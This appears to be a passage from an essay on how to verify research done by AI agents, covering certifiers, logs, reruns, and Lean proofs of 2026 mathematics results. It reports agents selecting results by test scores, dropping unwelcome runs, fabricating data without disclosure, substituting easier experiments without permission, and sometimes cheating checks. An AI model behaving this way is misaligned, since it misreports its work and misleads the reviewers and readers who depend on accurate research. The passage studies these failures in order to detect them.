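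As Vidal and Monperrus acknowledge, AICID does not decide whether an AI may be an author. It also can't make the operator understand the paper. Its more practical weakness is that operators decide when an agent has changed enough to need a new number, so an operator whose agent has had three papers retracted could register it again under a new number. Readers could still trace both numbers to the same ORCID, but confirming an ORCID account takes only an email address, and Vidal and Monperrus note that AI identities have obtained identifiers on existing systems. Resnik and colleagues, who want tracking numbers to help scientists spot an agent's recurring errors, admit that constant updates make it hard to say when it is still the same agent.

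The scheme also relies on operators to declare their agents, which the worst operators won't do. Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist, discovered that a journal had published an article under his name that he had never seen. In *False authorship* (2025), he examined the 53 articles in that journal with the fewest in-text citations, and at least 48 appeared to be AI-generated. Some carried the names of researchers at prestigious institutions. The journal seemed to be using the names to improve its standing.

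Spinellis would have been the obvious person to blame for an article he knew nothing about. An AICID would not have helped, since whoever produced the article wanted it to look human-written. An honest journal can prevent most such cases by asking each named author to confirm the paper through a university email address or an established ORCID account. Certifying authors would need the same protection, because operators of low-quality agents would have good reason to use a respected certifier's name without permission.

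### How many papers could one person certify?

No one has measured how many papers one person could certify in a year, but a rough estimate is 20 for computational papers like the plant-disease one. This assumes that a full-time certifier has 1,200 hours a year for the work, after holidays, administration and keeping up with her field. It also assumes that each paper takes her 60 hours: 40 to check the argument, code, run record and references, 10 to answer reviewers, and 10 to answer later questions, at an hour a year for ten years.

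But some papers will fail, and she spends 40 hours on those too. Suppose half of the agent's papers have a serious flaw and she catches four in five of those. Out of ten papers, she rejects four and signs six, one of which is flawed. The ten take 6 × 60 + 4 × 40 = 520 hours. At that rate, she signs about 14 papers a year, and about two of them are flawed.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. A professor with a quarter of that time could sign three or four papers. If AI tools cut the 40 hours to 10 without missing more flaws, the full-time certifier could sign about 33. If each paper were a field trial that took 200 hours to check, including site visits, she could sign about three. The share of flaws she catches matters even more than the hours. If she caught three in ten, close to the share of planted errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found, two in five of the papers she signed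 would be flawed.

On the original assumptions, one certifier would need about seven years to certify FARS's 166 papers. That slowness may be the main advantage of certification. If a journal accepted agents' papers only with a certifier's signature, the operator would have to find someone willing to spend 40 hours on each paper, and would think harder about which ones deserved it. A submission fee also raises the operator's costs, but it doesn't get the paper checked.

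### The signatory as scapegoat

Now suppose the certifier is a postdoctoral researcher on a one-year contract, and her laboratory expects her to sign 100 papers a year. That leaves 12 hours for each paper. When a reader discovers the missing run, the university dismisses her, the laboratory hires a replacement, and the agent goes on producing papers.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the command to close it had been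 sent. The operators relied on the light, made the accident worse and took much of the blame. Someone who certifies AI research from the manuscript alone is in much the same position.

Resnik and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rule is "drastic and punitive", since universities don't usually hold a senior scientist fully responsible for a student's misconduct. They answer that leaving nobody responsible is morally indefensible. But those aren't the only choices. Elish worries that the wrong person will take the blame, and a convenient signatory is attractive because people feel that someone must be held accountable. The law article *Scientific Muse & Misuse* (2025) divides liability according to control. That principle protects the postdoc better, because the laboratory set her quota and released the papers, and so should answer for both.

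The certifier should answer for the checks she said she had made. Suppose she signs a statement that she read the whole log and trained the program from ten new starting points, but did not examine the labels on the photographs. She would be at fault if the log plainly showed the agent dropping a bad run, but she would have misled nobody if the labels later proved wrong. On the estimate above, even careful certifiers would sign about two flawed papers a year, and a journal that punished them for every flaw would soon lose them all.

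Holding a named person responsible for an AI's research is fair only if she has enough time, the full run record, and the freedom to refuse to sign without losing her job. Editors can ask whether she had these, and an operator who wants a reputable signature has a reason to provide them. If the operator kept only the manuscript and the final script, she can test the script but can't vouch for how the agent chose its results, and she should say so or decline to sign.

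## Can records and reruns replace questioning the author?

Anyone with the full run record, not just the certifier, can look up how the agent chose its results, so it is unclear how much the certifier's signature still adds. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, want researchers to stop arguing about whether AI is an author or a tool, and instead to package, store and inspect its part in the research as they would a dataset or a piece of software. Readers would then trust a paper because they could check it, and care less about who signed it. Binkyte and colleagues demonstrate this only for writing a literature review, but they mean it to cover research agents too.

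An operator can give reviewers four kinds of evidence. The table shows what reviewers would learn from each about the missing run in the plant-disease paper.

| Evidence | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | An agent ran the experiments |
| Decision record | The agent excluded one run as an outlier, and nobody checked why |
| Full run record | The run finished normally with 76.5%, and the agent then changed the script to skip it |
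| Code and data to rerun | The four remaining runs do average 84.0% |

### Disclosure

Journals mostly ask researchers to disclose their use of AI, which is the weakest kind of evidence, and researchers seldom do. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025), later published in *PNAS*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, nearly always one that required disclosure. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. Even then, they estimate, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Two thirds of the disclosures came from journals with a policy, roughly what one would expect if the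 policies made no difference.

The true disclosure rate may be somewhat higher, because He and Bu counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgements, and some journals want them elsewhere. Their method also can't distinguish a paper that a chatbot drafted from one whose grammar it corrected. Medical journals have found more disclosure among the manuscripts they receive. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters that put the rate between 3.3% and 5.7%, which is still low given how common AI use is.

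He and Bu suggest that some authors don't know the rules and that others fear readers will think less of their work. The fear is reasonable, since an operator who admits that an agent did the research risks a rejection that a less honest operator avoids. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, complains that a single checkbox doesn't distinguish a grammar check from an autonomous discovery, and he proposes four levels of AI involvement. The top two would require a statement of what the AI contributed. This would make honest disclosures more useful, but it wouldn't give anyone a new reason to be honest. An operator could also truthfully declare the highest level without telling the reviewer that a run is missing.

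### Writing decisions down as they happen

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. He recommends keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. In the plant-disease project, one entry might say that the agent excluded a run after seeing its score and that nobody had looked into it. A reviewer could read fifty such entries in half an hour. With a record made at the time, reviewers also don't have to rely on a model's later explanations, which are only modest evidence of how it decides.

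Someone can record a decision only if they recognise it as one when it happens. This is hard because an agent makes hundreds of choices, and discarding an outlier may look like routine tidying until a reviewer asks about it.

*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) offers a way to decide which choices need attention. It defines verification debt as the checking that somebody still has to do before anyone can rely on a result. A wild idea creates no debt while everyone treats it as untested. The debt begins when a later step depends on the idea, and it grows with every further step. If nobody checks why the agent dropped the run, the 84.0% depends on an unchecked choice, the claimed two-point improvement depends on the 84.0%, and the next project may start from that claim.

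Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that researchers keep a map of the project that links its questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. The map shows whether a person or an AI system contributed each item, and whether anyone has checked it. At points they call decision gates, an accountable person must either make sure the next stage rests on checked work or openly accept that it doesn't. A transcript can't replace the map, because it doesn't show which claims have to change when an early assumption turns out wrong. Agents could draft the map, but people would have to confirm it, which would be slow at the scale of their own example, OpenAI's release of more than 700 mathematics manuscripts, some of which it later revised or withdrew.

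### Twenty tries and one paper

A full run record adds something that a short record can easily miss, which is the number of things the agent tried.

Suppose an agent has data from a trial of a fertiliser on 20 crops, each grown on its own plots, and the fertiliser does nothing. The agent runs one test per crop at the usual 5% level, so each test has a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there. The chance that all 20 tests correctly find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false discovery is therefore

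1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With 100 crops it would be over 99%.

The most impressive result is for barley, with a p-value of 0.03, and the agent writes a paper about it. The p-value means that a single test of a useless fertiliser would look at least this good 3% of the time. But the best of 20 such tests would look this good about 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). A reviewer who has only the paper sees strong evidence, but with the run record they could count the tests and see that the evidence is weak. They also need that count to apply the standard correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests and would have required a p-value below 0.0025 for barley.

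Rerunning the analysis doesn't expose the problem, because the barley data are genuine, the code is correct, and the p-value comes out at 0.03 every time. A new trial on barley probably would expose it, since a useless fertiliser has only a 5% chance of passing again, but that takes another growing season.

In practice, an agent more often analyses the same plots in 20 different ways. Those tests overlap, so the chance of a false discovery is below 64%, and a reviewer needs to see the analyses to judge how far below.

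### Do logs expose the selection?

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and a version of The AI Scientist, for this kind of selection. Machine-learning researchers normally develop a method on one part of their data and keep another part, the test data, for a final check. Researchers who choose a method by its test score are doing what the agent did with barley. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best development scores had the worst test score, and ran each agent's selection step again.

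The reversal would not have affected a sound procedure. The AI Scientist had never picked the candidate with the worst development scores before the reversal, but it did so 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

The team also looked for data leakage, which happens when information from the test data gets into the training. They mislabelled 20% or 30% of the examples, so that a valid score should be about 80% or 70% at most. Neither agent trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had sometimes made up its own data or used only part of what it was given, and its papers did not always mention this.

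Luo and colleagues tested whether records help by giving an AI auditor 200 projects for each of four faults, half of them with the fault. With only the papers, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, and it caught 67% of the cases of selective reporting, up from 32%. The team had planted some of the other faults by hand and told the auditor what to look for, so faults in a real submission might be harder to find. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that records help an auditor find faults that can't be seen in the paper alone. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

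The auditor also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If ten of 100 submissions had a given fault, it would flag about eight of those ten and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. The model dates from spring 2025 and a current one would probably do better, but an editor should treat such a flag as a reason to ask questions, not to reject the submission.

### What should have been there

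Some faults leave no trace in the log. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, planted faults in eight small study packages and showed each package to 18 AI judges. At least 16 judges noticed the fault when it left a contradiction, such as two methods with unequal computing budgets. Just one or two noticed it when the only sign was something missing, such as a required results file that the study had never produced. Most of the others declined to give a verdict, which was reasonable because they had no list of what the package should contain.

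The missing run left a contradiction in the plant-disease paper. If the agent had also changed "five" to "four" in the methods section, no reviewer would have had a reason to ask about the run.

Waks and Glocker propose a study contract, a plan that a person approves before the work starts and that the agent can't alter afterwards. It lists every run the study should include. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the report must account for the other four. A repeated attempt counts as another try at the same run, so an agent can't retry a run until it goes well and then present it as a fresh success. Their checking program caught all eight planted faults, but it was given the rule to apply to each package in advance, so its score can't fairly be compared with the judges'.

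At least one research team already works much like this. *LoopTitan* (2026), a paper on the design of language models, comes with a public record of 482 runs, including 31 that failed or were stopped, from 12 studies over 36 days. Agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, while researchers approved each study's plan and logged their decisions with reasons. The software creates an entry for each run while it is still waiting for a processor, before anyone knows whether the result will be welcome.

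### Running the code again

Rerunning a paper's code is the easiest of several checks that people tend to confuse. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from reproducing a result without the paper's code, using only its description and the same data. Replication applies similar methods to new data. A rerun catches a reported number that the code never produced. Working from the description can also catch a mistake in the code, because a second person writing new code is unlikely to make the same mistake. Of the three checks, only replication would expose the barley result, because that requires new data.

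Few papers have ever had any of these checks. Kohler and colleagues note that large projects have needed hundreds of trained researchers to assess a negligible fraction of the literature. Agents could make the computational checks routine. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer reruns each study from its records before the agent that wrote it revises the paper. The reviewer is built on a different family of models, which makes it less likely to share the author's blind spots. Fujimura reports all five final runs rather than the best one, and each ended in a paper whose results others can recompute.

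### An experiment with 936 agents

A much larger trial ran from August 19 to November 12, 2026, on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, 936 agents took part from 35 laboratories, some of them connected with Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich. People chose the broad themes and set the budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, experiments and analyses. Times Higher Education reports that each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication, in areas such as the further training of language models and their inner workings. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they set up themselves.

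Two AI judges then scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human preprints without being told which were which. iXBT reported these average scores out of 10.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The human lead in novelty looks small here, but the study also found that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, agents tended to produce small variations on existing tests.

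The rigour scores need more caution, because they came from AI judges, which may prefer prose like their own. A judge who reads only a manuscript is also rating how rigorous the research sounds, so the plant-disease paper, with its four consistent runs, would probably have scored well. The study's own findings support this doubt. According to its report, as quoted in Times Higher Education, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in experimental code when evaluation relied on the text alone.

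The agents did correct themselves in public. One posted an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" and added that such a correction shouldn't wait until the end. In some of the chat rooms, agents commonly withdrew mistaken claims before publication and reported negative findings as often as positive ones. This is more like a scientist correcting a draft in front of colleagues than a journal retracting an article. It is still encouraging, since scientists often find such corrections embarrassing. An agent may admit mistakes more readily because it has no reputation to protect.

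In the last week one laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers ran the code on the original data as well as reading the manuscript, and this caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed. The Vietnamese news agency TTXVN's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when important criticisms were tested against the code and data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. It doesn't make clear whether this was the paper's conclusion or the reviewer's. So either about half of the papers facing serious criticism were wrong, or about half of the serious criticisms were wrong and a journal that relied on them would have rejected sound work. Under both interpretations, reading the manuscript alone could not have settled these cases.

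All of this research was computational, so the code and data recorded nearly everything that happened. The laboratories themselves also reported how much their staff had intervened.

### Who has time to read the log?

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that a team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs behind two agent-written papers, or more than 50 hours per paper. Reviewers might normally spend five. The team's job was bigger than checking a result, because they wanted to know why the agents had fallen short, and each agent had up to six days to work. Even so, a journal that requires full logs and sends them to three unpaid reviewers should expect nobody to read them.

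People who read the logs find important problems. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), researchers went through the logs of 64 agent submissions by hand and found that agents had replaced required work with fewer experiments or easier comparisons without permission. Some had relied on their own check, which didn't cover the original plan, and kept relying on it through later reviews. A reviewer who saw only that the check had passed would have been wrongly reassured.

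Software could read the logs, but how well that works depends on how the agent kept them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of three research systems, planted the same number of errors in each set, and had AI auditors look for them. The auditors did best with the structured records from the paper's own system and worse with the other two, one of which had left its logs, code, data and figures in an unstructured folder. The developers were not neutral, since they were testing their own format, but the result suggests that journals should require operators to keep records and specify how to keep them.

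Automated checks also find only the errors that somebody anticipated. In the research for *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which Claude designed, ran and wrote up under a human author's direction, one study audited the wrong program 384 times. Every automated check passed because each one tested whether the program was the same in all conditions, which it was. Claude discovered the mistake while reading a sheet of results, when it noticed that a program's output didn't match its description on the sheet.

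Reviewers don't have to read everything, though. A one-page list of every run, with its score and the reason for any exclusion, would expose both the barley paper and the missing run. Random checks also help. If five of a log's 400 steps are bad, a reviewer who reads 40 steps at random has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one. An operator who expected such checks would have a reason to read the log first.

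### Records in the operator's hands

All these methods assume that the record is genuine, and the operator usually controls it. One safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper about a self-improving research agent, deposits fingerprints along with its results, the agents' notebooks and the programs that verify the results. Fingerprints show that nobody has altered the files since the deposit. But an operator who deletes a run from the log before calculating the fingerprint gets one that is just as valid. Waks and Glocker say that the observations have to reach the record by a path that the agent can't alter. The operator must not be able to alter that path either.

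An operator can also cheat without editing anything. Suppose he starts 20 agents on the fertiliser data, one for each crop, and submits only the paper about barley. The barley agent's log is complete and genuine, and it contains a single test. But the other 19 logs stay on his computer, and the chance that at least one of the 20 agents would find an effect by chance was still 64%.

Medicine handles a similar problem by having researchers register trials before they enrol patients, so that trials with disappointing results stay on record. Operators could likewise register each session before it starts, and a reviewer could then see that the barley paper came from one of 20 sessions. Someone other than the operator would have to record the time, because otherwise the operator could run all the sessions first and register only the best one. The company that hosts the model is well placed to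 do this, because every request passes through its servers. But it would have to agree to keep the records, and it would have no record of sessions that an operator ran on his own machines with a downloadable model.

Some honest operators can't publish everything. Binkyte and colleagues mention unpublished security flaws, and patients' records raise the same problem. In their own demonstration, they withheld the transcripts and timestamps to keep the review anonymous, and published fingerprints instead. A journal could let one trusted reviewer see the full record, but everyone else would then have to rely on that reviewer's judgment.

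### What nobody can run again

Many agents depend on models that only their developers can run. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of The AI Scientist's usual models because the model's developer had retired it in August 2025. Even an available model can produce different work from the same prompt, and *Infinity Machine* warns that rerunning one of its sessions will give different proposals. A reviewer can still check a result by running the saved code without the model that wrote it. These problems matter more when the reviewer wants to know whether the agent would have dropped a run that scored 92%.

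Physical measurements are a bigger obstacle. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes agents that chose a research question and investigated it on laboratory equipment. A reviewer with the resulting files could repeat every calculation, but would have to trust that the files came from that equipment and that somebody had set it up properly. If the instrument stamps and fingerprints each file as it records it, later tampering becomes harder, but this can't show that the right sample was in the machine.

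The fertiliser trial is even harder to verify. If someone invented the barley yields and typed them into a spreadsheet, the agent's log would still be complete, and rerunning its code would give the same p-value every time. An editor who doubts the yields has to ask whoever weighed the barley.

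## Does machine-checked proof settle the matter in mathematics?

All the evidence for a theorem is in its proof, so a reader who can follow every step doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. If a program can check the steps instead, it shouldn't matter whether a professor or an AI research agent wrote them. In 2026 AI systems resolved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and programs checked many of the proofs. This makes mathematics the most favorable case for judging research without an author to question.

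### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. The American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It combined about 300 pages of argument with about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, gave it to a team of 12 referees. After four years they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they never would, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem." The journal published the paper anyway in 2005.

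Hales was the kind of author peer review assumes. The referees still couldn't finish their review, because the proof was too long for them to check completely and they weren't willing to take his word for the rest.

Hales responded by organising a formal proof, one written so that a program can check every step. The project ran from 2003 to 2014. In *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017), he and 21 co-authors describe how they rewrote the argument for two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle. One part of the checking took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The formal proof removed the referees' remaining doubt, but very few theorems are worth 11 years of a team's work.

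### What Lean checks

Most of the AI proofs of 2026 use a newer system called Lean. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A small part of Lean, the kernel, tests each step of a proof against basic rules of logic. The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the AI model that found the proof is. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

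An author can misuse Lean in two easy ways, both of which are easy to detect. The author can fill a gap with a placeholder called "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof through with a warning, or add the missing step as an extra axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader only has to confirm that the list contains nothing beyond the three standard ones.

Making sure that the formal statement means what the paper claims is harder. Suppose a paper claims that some pattern appears at least n^(1/2) times among the first n whole numbers, or at least 100 times among the first 10,000. Whoever translates this into Lean may write the exponent as 1/2 without specifying that it is a fraction. Lean can then treat 1 and 2 as whole numbers, divide them and round down to 0. The bound becomes n^0, which is 1, so the formal theorem guarantees only that the pattern appears at least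 once. The kernel will correctly accept a proof of this theorem, but the paper's claim may still be false.

Someone who knows both the subject and Lean has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses to check that they match the paper. This is far less work than refereeing a paper. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, the formal files listed twelve main statements, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone checking the translation could read those instead of 249 pages. A certifying author could leave most of the checking to Lean and concentrate on the statements. Lean doesn't check whether the paper credits the right people or whether anyone understands the argument.

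### The first results of 2026

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, The Decoder reported, and others soon built on it. OpenAI later listed five resulting papers, one of which disproves the real-number case of the sum-product conjecture, a well-known claim about addition and multiplication.

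By August, mathematicians concerned about AI's effect on their subject had signed the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* expressed respect for the signers and presented ten more results. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI thought that claiming human authorship would misrepresent proofs an AI system had generated entirely, so it claimed none, but it took responsibility for their correctness.

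The complaints that followed were about credit. One of the results improves the best limit on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. He said this pointed to research misconduct. Another result shows that some groups, a basic structure in algebra, can't be approximated by simpler ones in a way mathematicians had long wondered about. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, OpenAI announced that there had been no progress on the main results of the ten problems for at least a decade, and later corrected this.

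A copied argument is as valid as an original one, so none of this casts doubt on the theorems. But readers use citations to find out where an idea came from and who can explain it. When no human author can explain the key step, the person who invented it ten years earlier is the next best person to ask.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had also not said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution.

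### Navier–Stokes and the Fields medallists

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. An internal model proved that a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, and so stop being smooth, in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model found the proof in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

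Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of starting from their work without crediting them, and that OpenAI denies it. A formal proof can't resolve a dispute like this because it doesn't show where the steps of its argument came from. The evidence would have to come from the model's logs and the company's records of what data it used.

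Twenty-seven winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the open letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11. They objected to companies using open problems to measure their models. A company doing this is finished once a problem is solved, whereas mathematicians often care more about the methods they learn on the way. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes a joint statement in which more than 8,000 signatories complained that OpenAI had left no time to write the proof up properly or cite earlier work.

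OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians and the company agreed to create an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer had also signed the medallists' letter. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. He also warns that it would be naive to think AI companies won't try to use the group's statements for publicity.

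The group soon had a large task. On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The company had begun training that model on August 28.

### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI published the results on October 6 in the 722 manuscripts that Resnik and Earp disagreed about. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, mostly by one fixed procedure.

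The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another paper shows that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, made a guide for computer scientists to more than 100 of the families and put a badge on those with a Lean proof. Readers needed the badge because the manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised ones could have problems.

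OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one contained a sign error, which is the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches. The error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying what some results assumed. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

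The share of main results with Lean proofs apparently changed little between October and late November. In October Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that OpenAI claimed to have formalised about 300 of them. On November 29, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42%, which is almost the same number if each manuscript has one main result. More than half the main results therefore probably had no formal proof at the start of December. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

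Formal proof also changes how much failed attempts matter. The p-value for barley became much weaker evidence once a reviewer knew about the other 19 tests, but a Lean-checked theorem is just as certain if the model failed on thousands of other problems first. An unformalised proof is more like the barley result. Suppose the model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems, and for 1% of the other 3,700 it writes a wrong proof that looks convincing. Those 37 wrong proofs would make up about one in nine of the apparent solutions. If the model were wrong as often but had attempted only 400 problems, all within its reach, there would be few false proofs or none. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed on, which would help readers judge the results that Lean hasn't checked.

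OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show how much help the model had.

Even experts had trouble reading the papers. In an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026), Lee describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the solution so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed significant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten,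 of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the papers he read cited other people's work better than before, and the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas called the release the start of a new era.

Lee also warns that AI-generated formalisations can contain errors, and mentions problems with the one for Navier–Stokes. The remedy is for people outside the company to examine the formal statement as well as the proof. Mathematicians did this very thoroughly for the year's most famous result.

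### Checking the biggest proofs of the autumn

On October 26 OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a computer has to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of simple conditions. There are 2^n ways to set the variables, and the hypothesis was that every method for solving the puzzle needs time that grows exponentially with n, even if more slowly than 2^n. Many results in computer science relied on this, but OpenAI's AI found a faster method. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published its own refutation. Lean had established that OpenAI's proof was correct, and the simpler proofs made it easier to understand why the hypothesis is false.

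The Riemann hypothesis has been harder to understand. It dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude over about six weeks. The proof consists of some 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days.

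The next day the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces, gives four reasons:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. The community put Mathlib's version of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that.
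4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code. This matters with AI-generated files because a program hidden in the source could in principle interfere with the check, and some agents cheat when they get the chance. Sutherland published his own verification log. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the log shows that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

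None of this required anyone to trust Alpöge. He works for Anthropic and announced the proof in the week the company went public, so he had an obvious reason to want it to be right. That interest would worry a reviewer of a drug trial, but it has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. He also did not have to understand everything. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he acknowledges presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

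The Lean community had full confidence in the Riemann proof after a day, although no person had read all of it. This is strong evidence against an old objection to formal proof. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. They thought long formal verifications would never earn that trust, because nobody would want to read them.

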